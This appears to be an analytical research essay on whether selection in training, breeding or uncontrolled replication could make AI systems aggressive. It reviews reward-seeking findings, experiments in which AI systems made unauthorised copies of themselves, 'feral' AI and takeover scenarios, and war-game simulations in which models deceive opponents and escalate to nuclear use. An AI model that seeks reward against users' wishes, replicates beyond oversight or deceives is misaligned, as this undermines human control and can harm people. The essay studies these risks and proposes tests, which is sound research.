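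This is a good answer to the fear that AI systems will turn selfish against their makers' wishes. It is a much weaker answer to the fear that they will be aggressive, because, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge, some makers want aggression. People bred some dogs to fight, and an army that keeps whichever AI systems are most lethal is domesticating them too. A good guard dog is gentle with its family and dangerous to strangers. In Choi and Bowles's simulation, war depended on a similar combination of devotion to one's own group and hostility to others. Selecting for obedience would not prevent that combination, and an army would have good reason to select for both traits.

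The comparison with airlines has a similar weakness. An unsafe airline endangers its own customers, who can switch to another airline. If one company's AI agents sabotage another's, the victims are the other company's customers, and the first company's customers may be satisfied.

### When the breeders lose control

Boudry and Friederich would worry if AI systems "went feral", meaning that they copied themselves with some variation, without human supervision, and competed for computing time and money. They also can't rule out that somebody will set up such a contest on purpose. They quote a scenario by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos in which millions of robots fight over a walled-off factory and the winners use it to make more robots like themselves. But they don't think every escape from human control would lead to blind selection, because intelligent systems might plan their own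 development, much as breeders plan the development of dogs.

The dispute sharpened in 2026, when Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned in *Evolvable AI* that AI capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. In May, Boudry argued again, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. He goes through Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's objections one by one in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*

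One objection is that farmers select animals for traits like milk and fur, which don't affect how easy the animals are to control. Developers select AI systems for intelligence, which is what lets humans control other species. Boudry replies that chess programs now far outplay any grandmaster but are no harder to control. But a chess program can only move pieces on a board. An agent with a bank account can do much more with any extra intelligence, so the comparison is weaker evidence than Boudry suggests.

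Müller and colleagues also point out that although a company may breed its model for docility, others can modify it and favour versions that hold users' attention, get past filters or carry out attacks. Boudry answers that this is still breeding, but by many breeders. Their different aims make it less likely that all AI systems will turn out selfish, just as dog breeders have produced many kinds of dog. This offers some reassurance about a united AI takeover, but less about conflict between AI systems, which a few aggressive breeds would be enough to start.

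Tierra is the clearest example of what blind selection does to software. In this sealed digital world, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved, and so did parasites of the parasites. Nobody had programmed them to exploit each other, and they had no human text to learn it from. Müller and colleagues think some current research is moving in this direction. They cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite themselves and the better versions produce further versions. Boudry objects that these agents survive by doing well on programming tests that people chose, so people still control their breeding.

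In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that even breeding can go wrong, because developers can judge a complicated system only by its behaviour, and tests may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. They accept that this ability did not come from evolution, but say it makes uncontrolled evolution possible. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders have always judged animals by what they could see, and that current models have no drives of their own and no stake in whether they survive.

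The self-copying experiments weaken his position somewhat, because they show that AI systems already have one of the abilities they would need to go feral. But they don't show a population of such systems surviving on its own for many generations, which blind selection requires. Nobody has settled how close AI systems can get to surviving this way before the risk is too high. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask for measurable thresholds and want regulators to assess both the model and the whole system around it.

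Both sides would ban the release of self-replicating agents and think such agents would be very hard to eradicate. Attempts to destroy them would leave the ones best at evading destruction, much as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria. Boudry expects a long arms race like the one against computer viruses, with docile AI systems hunting down feral ones. He thinks humanity would survive, since parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But even his optimistic view implies a lasting conflict between two populations of AI systems.

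### Selection inside training

Developers decide which models to release, but they don't choose every habit a model acquires in training. In reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, a model attempts a task many times, and the kinds of attempt that score well become more likely. Evolutionary game theory uses a very similar rule, the *replicator dynamics*, under which a strategy spreads if it does better than average. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that some standard learning rules reduce to these dynamics as their steps become very small. Selection can therefore act on the possible behaviours of a single model, without anything reproducing or dying.

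Suppose a model competes for contracts in a simulation and sabotages a rival in 20% of its attempts. Those attempts score 6 on average and the rest score 5, so the overall average is 5.2. If each round reweights the two kinds of attempt in proportion to their average scores, the share with sabotage rises to 0.2 × 6 / 5.2, or about 23%, after one round and to about 61% after ten.

Biologists calculate such changes with the *Price equation*. When traits pass on unchanged, it is:

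change in a trait's average = covariance of the trait with success / average success

In the example, this is 0.16 / 5.2, or about 3 percentage points in the first round. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the equation to track traits that spread in language models even though the reward doesn't target them. The sabotage in the example might contribute nothing to the score. Perhaps the model tends to sabotage rivals in the attempts where it plans carefully, and the planning earns the extra point. Sabotage would still become more common, because the equation measures only whether sabotage and higher scores occur together.

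Training can reinforce a trait only if it sometimes appears. Human text matters to the argument from competition because pretraining on it gives a model a repertoire that includes threats, sabotage and revenge. Reward can then make any of these more frequent. A system that starts without human text would first have to discover them by chance.

In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduced *trait selection decomposition* in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). This mathematical framework describes which pressures in training make a trait more or less common, and they tested it on several models and training set-ups. It predicts that, for a given amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward for its own sake. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a toy model. The reasoning is that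 a habit of working out what the grader rewards gets reinforced in every task, while a trick that works only in chess gets reinforced only there.

This suggests that varied training might not favour hostility as such, because attacking others would be useless or harmful in most tasks. But a model that had learned to seek reward could still attack whenever it predicted that an attack would score well. Its aggression would be a conditional strategy and would not come from lasting hatred.

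It is uncertain how often training produces reward-seekers. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that versions of OpenAI's o3 from later in one training run more strongly favored what their grader would reward when it conflicted with what users or developers wanted. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes a similar test on Olmo 3, an open model, which did not find the effect. The models differ in many ways, so the second result doesn't refute the first, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking.

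### How training could produce spite

Spite is closer to what people fear than reward-seeking, which is at least indifferent to other agents. Macé and colleagues describe four ways training could produce spite.

The extension of Fearon's model showed that spite can win an agent better terms from its rivals, and training would then reinforce the spite. Spite should help most in games like Chicken, where each driver does better to swerve if the other seems likely to keep going. But in models of how preferences evolve, such spite gains no advantage when nobody can observe it.

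Models may also learn spite from people. If a developer trains a model to imitate someone who retaliates even at a loss, the model could match those examples well by acquiring a taste for revenge. Subtler errors could have a similar effect. Macé and colleagues note that human negotiators often overestimate how much one side must lose for the other to gain, and a model that learned from them might learn the same mistake.

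A reasonable policy can also generalise badly. Suppose several agents learn to cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. As long as nobody betrays anyone, no agent carries out the punishment, so training never penalises the agents for being too harsh. They would punish harshly only later, perhaps after an accident that looked like a betrayal.

The remaining way competition could select for aggression is the most direct, and it depends on how developers score agents. Suppose three agents compete, and agent A can either work normally or spend some of its effort sabotaging agent B. Sabotage lowers A's score by 1 and B's by 4.

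| | A works normally | A sabotages B |
|---|---|---|
| A's points | 8 | 7 |
| B's points | 10 | 6 |
| C's points | 6 | 6 |
| A's place | second | first |
| A's share of all points | 33% | 37% |

Suppose an AI agent, A, would score 8 points and lose to a rival, but could sabotage the rival and win with 7. Training discourages the sabotage if the developer rewards A for its own points, but encourages it if only the winner gets a reward. An agent could learn to sabotage rivals as a calculated means of winning. But if harming rivals nearly always helps, training might instead instil a simple preference for harming them, which could persist in settings where doing so no longer helps.

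Macé and colleagues therefore suggest selecting models by their absolute performance when they interact with each other. Ranking is harmless when contestants can't affect one another, as when a developer compares several separate answers to the same question. Absolute scoring removes the reward for hurting others at a loss to oneself, but it doesn't remove the reward for theft. If A also took 2 of the points B lost, it would end up with 9 and have a reason to attack under both ranking and absolute scoring.

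### Why spite is rare in nature

In the table, A's sabotage also helps C, which rises from last place to a tie for second without doing anything. With more rivals, more of the benefit goes to bystanders. If there were 100 rivals instead of two, with about 8 points each, sabotage would slightly reduce A's share of the total.

For this reason biologists expect true spite, in which an animal harms itself to harm another, to be rare. Harm is a negative benefit, so under the rule for kin selection spite can evolve only if relatedness is also negative, meaning that the victim is less likely than the average competitor to carry the same gene. With the numbers in the table, relatedness would have to be below −1/4. It averages −1/2 between rivals in a contest of three, so even indiscriminate spite can spread, but only −1/100 in a contest of 101. In a large population, a spiteful animal must therefore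 pick out non-relatives. Some bacteria do this chemically. They burst and release a toxin that kills other strains, but their own strain carries a gene that makes it immune.

AI training could reproduce these conditions. Macé and colleagues suggest that spite towards outsiders might arise if developers trained agents in groups, with something like relatedness within each group, and either made resources scarce or selected whichever group did better than the others. A tournament between teams of copies would fit this description closely, because each agent would have many identical allies and an easily recognised set of strangers to harm.

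### Whether copies would need a risk contract

Most of the traits that Hendrycks expects to spread, such as deception and self-preservation, can exist in a single agent. Coalitional aggression requires agents to attack together, which Tooby and Cosmides thought very difficult for most animals. They proposed the risk contract to explain how humans manage it. Neither they nor Hendrycks applied it to copies of one AI model, so the argument below extends their reasoning.

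The contract's hardest problem is free-riding, and whether copies have this problem depends on what their developers reward. Suppose ten copies can join an attack, and each one that joins gives up 1 point and adds 3 points to spoils that all ten share equally. A copy that joins gets back 0.3 points of the 3 it adds, so it loses 0.7 overall, while the team gains 2. Training that rewards each copy for its own result will teach the model they share to stay behind, while training that rewards the team's result will teach it to fight. Identical copies are therefore not automatically loyal to each other. However, a developer that kept whichever model's team did best would favour fighters under either reward, since ten fighters earn 2 points each and ten shirkers earn nothing.

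Shared risk should matter much less to copies of an AI model than to people. Under the risk contract, a man who faces certain death should run. But if one copy of a model is deleted, its developer can start another, and the model loses nothing that affects how widely it spreads. Training that rewarded only the team's result could therefore favour sending some copies to certain destruction. However, a copy may have memories that no other copy has, and a destroyed drone costs money to replace. Defeat could also lead the owner to abandon the model altogether, a risk that all the copies would share equally.

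Tooby and Cosmides also required that nothing useful for reproduction be wasted when a coalition member dies. Copies of an AI system come much closer to this than human fathers do, because when one copy stops running, another can use its computing time almost at once.

Dividing the spoils is easy if all the copies work for the same owner, since it doesn't matter which of them holds the winnings. It becomes difficult again if they work for different owners, because two copies with identical parameters still have opposed goals if one is told to enrich a shipping company and the other to enrich its competitor. The owners would then have to agree on shares, and each would have the usual reasons to cheat.

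Copies of a model may also coordinate more easily, because they will often react to the same news in the same way. They would then respond quickly to an attack, but just as quickly to a false report of one. They would also still need to recognise each other. In Chen's experiments, agents mostly stopped favouring group members who appeared under new names, so an enemy might infiltrate such a coalition just by using the right name.

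If this reasoning is right, a coalition of copies with one owner would resemble an ant colony more than a human raiding party. It would have little need for honour, fair shares or punishment of shirkers, because these solve problems the copies wouldn't have. The absence of these traits would therefore not show that the copies were peaceful. Such traits are more likely in coalitions of different models with different owners, whose members could desert, cheat each other or refuse the most dangerous job.

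Easier cooperation doesn't by itself give copies a reason to attack anyone. A team that developers reward for delivering parcels should become good at delivering parcels. Selection would favour joint attack only where attacking brought success, as in military competitions, contests scored by rank, or an uncontrolled struggle for computing power. Even then, companies might weaken that selection by copying each other's best designs, much as migration reduced war in Choi and Bowles's simulation by making groups more alike. Armies that keep their designs secret would not become more alike in this way.

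## How AI agents behave in simulated scarcity and war

Researchers have tested how AI agents compete by giving them a scarce resource to share, a small world to live in or a nuclear arsenal. Some of the agents ended up in what the researchers call tribes, and others used nuclear weapons. An agent that attacks in a simulation may do so for at least four reasons, and each calls for a different control:

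- Hostility: the agent values harm to another group. Researchers can test this by changing who the opponent is while keeping the opponent's conduct the same, or by letting the agent hurt a rival at a loss to itself.
- Calculation: attacking is a good way to win under the rules. If so, the attacks should stop when researchers change the payoffs and leave the story alone.
- Role-play: the prompt casts the model as a human leader, and the model produces what such a leader might do. Here researchers should keep the payoffs and remove the leader.
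- Wording: a sentence in the scenario, or the order of the options, tips the choice. Researchers can rephrase the prompt, shuffle the options and ask again.

These explanations can overlap. A model that imitates a shrewd general will also respond to payoffs, so passing one of these tests doesn't rule out the other explanations.

### Tribes whose members never met

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had three or four language-model agents share a supply that could serve only one or two of them at a time. In each round, every agent decided whether to request a unit. If the supply could meet all the requests, agents that requested a unit gained a point and agents that didn't lost one. Otherwise, the scores were reversed. Economists call this the El Farol problem, after a bar that is worth visiting only when it isn't crowded.

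The agents did worse than chance. With four agents and two units, larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the supply in 72.5% of rounds and smaller models in 53.8%, compared with 31.25% for agents that tossed coins. The gap between large and small models is less certain than the gap between either group and chance, because the runs also differed in other ways, such as the personalities in the prompts.

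Mori and Johnson's explanation is that agents that see the same recent history and reason alike tend to make the same choice. If each of N agents requests a unit with probability p, and the choices of any two agents have correlation r, the variance of total demand is:

N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × r]

If four agents each request a resource half the time, the variance of their total demand is 1 when they choose independently and 2.5 when the correlation between any two agents' choices (r) is 0.5. With correlated choices, demand swings more widely and is more likely to exceed the supply, even if no agent is greedy or hostile.

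Mori and Johnson then sorted 154 agents from 43 runs by their behaviour. They labelled 48.1% of them opportunistic, 27.3% aggressive and 24.7% conservative. On average, the opportunistic agents requested a unit in about 85% of rounds, the aggressive ones in 59% and the conservative ones in 20%. "Aggressive" is an odd name for the middle type, because those agents added to an overload in only 21% of rounds, while the opportunistic agents did so in 74%.

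The paper calls these types tribes, but their members didn't act together. After the runs, a clustering program set to find three groups sorted agents from separate runs by behavior, so most members of a "tribe" had never played in the same game. Even agents in the same game couldn't communicate and didn't know who the other players were.

The prompts explain much of why some agents turned out conservative and others opportunistic. Most agents received a short personality prompt, and 58% of those told to be cautious turned out conservative, while 73% of those told to be optimistic turned out opportunistic. Three optimists competing for one unit overloaded the supply in 89% of rounds, compared with 25% for three cautious agents. Mori and Johnson did not test a group made up only of agents with no personality prompt, which would be a useful control. To look for hostility, researchers would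 also have to identify the rivals to each agent and let it give up something to deprive one of them of its unit.

### Tribes that a programmer built

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, used the same kind of game but added groups that affected their members' behavior. Seven agents competed for one to six units. They ran on six models with 124 to 410 million parameters, small enough to run on a device without an internet connection.

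Each model received only a string of past demand numbers and predicted the next one. A separate program turned this prediction into a forecast, the probability that the supply would be enough. How far the agent followed this forecast depended on its disposition, a number from 0 to 1. If the forecast was 0.8, an agent with a disposition of 1 requested a unit with probability 0.8, while an agent with a disposition of 0 requested one with probability 0.2.

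Johnson could vary four things separately: the mix of models, whether agents' dispositions changed with experience, whether agents formed tribes, and how scarce the supply was. When the supply was scarce, identical agents that never learned caused the fewest overloads. Mixing the models and letting them learn made overloads more common, though adding tribes cut the rate by 11.9 percentage points when the supply was two units. When the supply was plentiful, mixed models that learned caused almost no overloads, and adding tribes made overloads slightly more common.

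The tribes reduced overloads because all seven agents seldom made a request at once. The agents usually split into two groups of three and one loner, and one group tended to follow its forecasts while the other tended to do the opposite. Johnson compares the possible swings in demand by adding the squares of the group sizes, which gives 3² + 3² + 1² = 19 for this split and 7² = 49 for a single group of seven.

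With one unit available, the agents in tribes that followed their forecasts won 84.2% of rounds, even though the supply was overloaded in 91.5%. The winners of an overloaded round are the agents that did not request the unit. These agents could therefore have won at most 8.5% of rounds by making a request, and most of their wins came from holding back. Johnson nonetheless likens the result to the tribal dominance in the novel *Lord of the Flies*.

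The models saw only numbers, so they can't have been playing tribal leaders or responding to a warlike story. Johnson's program created the tribes, tracked each agent's loyalty, and moved agents whose loyalty ran low to a tribe with a similar disposition. Johnson leaves open whether agents would form such groups by themselves. One control would be to assign agents to tribes at random. If overloads fell just as much, the benefit would come from dividing the population rather than from grouping similar agents.

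### Theft and manifestos in a small world

Agents had much more freedom in *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated world that begins with 20 agents on a 50-by-50 grid. They gain energy by eating, lose some every turn, and die when it runs out or after 100 turns. They can send messages, give energy to a neighbour or steal it, leave written notes, and produce offspring that inherit their personality with small changes. The researchers ran eight versions of this world five times each. A version of DeepSeek-R1 made the agents' decisions, and Claude models labelled the events in the logs.

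Conflict was rare. Agents gave energy away in every version, and altruistic acts often outnumbered purely selfish ones in Claude's labelling. The highest average for aggression labels was 0.12 per agent, in a version where agents couldn't see each other's notes. When food was plentiful, the averages were 0.093 for aggression and 0.055 for territorial behaviour.

The researchers also had Claude label behaviour in whole communities of agents. Conflict was most common in the version with plentiful food, where the rates, adjusted for community size, were 0.33 for aggression, 0.233 for territorial conflict and 0.367 for displays of dominance. The researchers suggest that well-fed agents were under less pressure to cooperate and were better able to defend an area. Tooby and Cosmides also linked war to plentiful food, but their argument about spare men doesn't apply to these agents. Agents in this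 version also had a longer memory, but that can't be the whole explanation, because another version combined the longer memory with scarce food and had less conflict.

Agents formed coalitions by agreeing in messages to explore together or by passing on notes for others to spread. These coalitions shared food, maps and advice. The clearest cases of aggression were thefts by single agents, which are not coalitional aggression. In one theft, an agent took 20 units of energy from another and announced that it was asserting its dominance.

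The community rates also don't show that groups attacked each other. A program sorted agents into communities by how much they interacted, and it counted thefts and gifts as equally strong ties. Two agents that kept robbing each other could therefore end up in the same community. Because Claude labelled the combined logs of a community's members, some of the territorial conflict may have been between those members.

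The agents' writing was more warlike than most of their actions. Late in one run, a note called the "domination protocol" proposed uniting everyone under central leadership and eliminating rival groups. Another ordered all agents to report to a command hub. Agents then wrote manifestos for freedom, followed by a threat to destroy anyone who collaborated without permission. This sequence resembles accounts of revolutions, which are common in human writing.

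The experiment's design also encouraged some of this aggression. To offset the model's cooperative habits, the researchers gave agents random levels of traits such as honesty and dominance. The usual prompt also told agents that they were free to compete or fight, among other things. The researchers ran versions that left out either the traits or this part of the prompt, but only with scarce food. They would need to test agents without assigned traits when food is plentiful to learn whether plenty makes agents aggressive or only gives those with aggressive traits more opportunity. Researchers could also test for group hostility in the same simulated world by checking whether victims of theft retaliate against the thief's offspring and companions as well as the thief.

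### War games before 2026

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of invented countries. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably. Some got into arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear strikes.

The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Unlike most of this research, the study had people face the same decisions as the models. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen and colleagues say only that they can be. The results don't support the inference from ancestry. But the models also changed their answers when details of the scenario changed, so their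 aggression depended partly on how the researchers described the crisis.

Later studies have used more demanding tests. Payne gave newer models long crises in which they could build a reputation and then exploit it. Jensen and colleagues used real countries and repeated each question to check whether the answer stayed the same. Neither study included human players.

### What Payne's simulated leaders did

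Payne, whose 2018 book predicted that AI would favour the attacker, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other side's move and announced what they intended to do. They then chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action didn't have to match the announcement.

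In 95% of the games, at least one side reached or passed the level of tactical nuclear use. This may overstate the number of actual strikes, since two of the steps above that level are threats of a strategic attack. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose lesser steps that the game's random accidents raised to the maximum.

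Threats rarely worked. After an action at the nuclear level, the opponent backed off only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. The mildest action any model took was moving forces back to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of choices.

The models also deceived each other. When the stakes were low, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. When the stakes were higher, it went beyond its announcement in 60% to 70% of cases, and opponents failed to adjust even though they could see its record. GPT-5.2 developed a reputation for restraint, and Gemini predicted that this restraint would continue just before GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear attack.

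The models explained their choices mostly in terms of credibility, reputation and opportunities that might not return. Playing a declining power, Claude reasoned that backing down would invite challenges all over the world. GPT-5.2 often wrote that it wanted to avoid a nuclear spiral, and when it chose nuclear strikes, it limited them to military targets. Gemini described its unpredictability as a tool. Fearon's theory deals with reasons like these, which have little to do with hatred of the other side. However, a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice.

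The rules made escalation a good strategy. After each turn, territory shifted towards the side that had chosen the more escalatory action, by an amount that depended on how far apart the two actions were. A large enough lead ended the game. Threats of a strategic strike won less territory until one side had used a tactical nuclear weapon, which gave both sides a reason to use one. The models weren't given the numbers behind these rules, but they could see the territory change.

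One side's gain was always the other's loss, and they had no way to agree on a division that would leave both better off. Destroyed forces mattered only if they affected later fighting. In Fearon's terms, the losses from war counted for so little that there was hardly any bargaining range. Payne suggests that training may have made models unable to capitulate, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The scoring offers a simpler explanation for why they never gave way. Researchers could test this by replaying the same crises under rules that make both sides lose by fighting and let either propose a split.

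The scenarios encouraged escalation. In one, the leaders were told that hesitation meant annihilation and that success required decisive nuclear action. In another, they were told that defeat would mean prison or execution, and that they had to consider all options. Even the alliance scenario included a warning that backing down would drive allies away.

Wording may also explain part of the most striking result, the effect of deadlines on GPT-5.2. The model lost all its games without a deadline but won 75% of those with one. With a deadline, its median peak of escalation rose from moving tactical nuclear weapons forward to threatening a strategic strike. But the scenarios with deadlines also described more desperate situations, and Payne accepts that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. Running each scenario both with and without a deadline would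 separate them.

The prompts also gave each leader a biography, which described one of them, Premier Beta, as cunning, dramatic and unpredictable. Models in this role used the description in their reasoning. Gemini wrote that its dramatic style kept opponents guessing, and Claude wrote that its reputation for unpredictability would do the same. Payne had every model play both leaders and found that each kept its own style, so the biographies can't explain the differences between models. They could still explain some of the aggression the models shared. A control could keep the payoffs but recast the leaders as two companies competing for a market, or it could leave out the biographies.

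Games between copies of the same model offer some evidence on whether identical AI systems would stick together. Claude's game against itself ended in a decisive victory after seven turns, and Gemini's after nine. The two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never went further than announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. The evidence is weak because each model played itself only once, but it fits the argument that copies with opposed goals are not automatically loyal to each other.

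The design did not test directly for hostility. A simple addition would let the winner keep striking after its victory was secure, at some loss to itself. A calculating agent should stop, whereas a spiteful one might continue.

### The same crisis, asked five times

Jensen and colleagues asked models single questions instead of having them play a long game. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on crises and the rest on arms control or the spread of nuclear weapons. In the crisis scenarios, a model advised a country either not to escalate or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. Eight models answered every version of each scenario five times, with the options in random order, which produced about 380,000 answers.

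The models chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of their answers about crises, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together made up from 8% of answers for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Gemini recommended no escalation most often, in 58% of its answers, but it also recommended a nuclear strike most often, in 1.9%.

GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies. When Jensen and colleagues asked it for advice in their benchmark, it hardly ever chose to use nuclear weapons, but in Payne's simulation it reached tactical nuclear use or beyond in 64% of its games, and in every game with a deadline. Repetition explains some of this difference. A model with an independent 2% chance of choosing a strike on each turn has a 33% chance of choosing at least one in 20 turns. The rest could come from the scoring, the deadlines or the way a crisis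 builds up over time. A fixed urge to attack would be a poor explanation, since the same model showed so little of it in the benchmark.

The other scenarios also provide evidence against a general preference for confrontation. Models advised countries against building nuclear weapons at least 99% of the time. GLM and Gemini refused to cooperate on arms control in about 70% of answers. Claude was among the most restrained models in a crisis, but it refused arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

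The models also often changed their answers when nothing important in the question had changed. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek was the least consistent, and 78% of its nuclear answers came from prompts where it also gave non-nuclear answers. This inconsistency is a reason for caution about Payne's results too, because a pair of models usually played a given scenario only once.

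Jensen and colleagues tested the effect of wording by adding two sentences to otherwise identical crises. One said that the country's survival was at stake, and the other raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The additions increased the rate of nuclear threats by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, but had no clear effect on the other five models.

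Changing the country had a larger effect. Averaged over all the models, the nuclear rate was 31% when they advised North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States. This looks more like role-play than hostility, because the models were helping North Korea. They may have predicted what its government would do, or taken its military position into account. When Jensen and colleagues examined a sample of the reasoning, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. They also cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended nuclear strikes much less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. If the payoffs are the same in both languages, calculating them can't explain that difference.

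To test for hostility to a particular country, researchers would have to keep the advised country the same and change its opponent. If the opponents' conduct and both sides' forces also stayed the same, a model that recommended harsher action against one opponent would be treating the two differently because of who they were. It could still be doing so because it believed one country was more dangerous, so the scenario would also have to state how each would respond.

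Jensen and colleagues repeated some of the benchmark's questions, this time letting models reject all the answers and propose something else. Models did so in 14 of 24 arms control cases, each time proposing conditional cooperation, and in 12 of 64 crisis cases. Bargaining usually involves conditional offers, so an experiment that leaves them out can make an agent look less willing to compromise than it is.

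### Newer models and agents at work

The models in these war simulations are older than some of those in Chen's minimal-group experiments, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The models Chen tested differed so much that we can't assume newer ones would act as GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4 did in a simulated crisis. A newer model might find a compromise that an older one missed, but it might also find a better way to win, so it wouldn't necessarily be more peaceful.

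Deployed agents also differ from the models in a simulation because their owners give them tools, documents and standing instructions. Any of these could change an agent's behaviour, so Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each complete system.

Records of agents with different owners competing for the same computing time would be a better test than a war game, especially if the agents had not been asked to imitate a human leader. If one company's agent blocked another's, researchers could check whether the blocked agent retaliated only against the one that blocked it or against every agent from the same company, whether other agents joined in, and whether they stopped once retaliation no longer benefited them.
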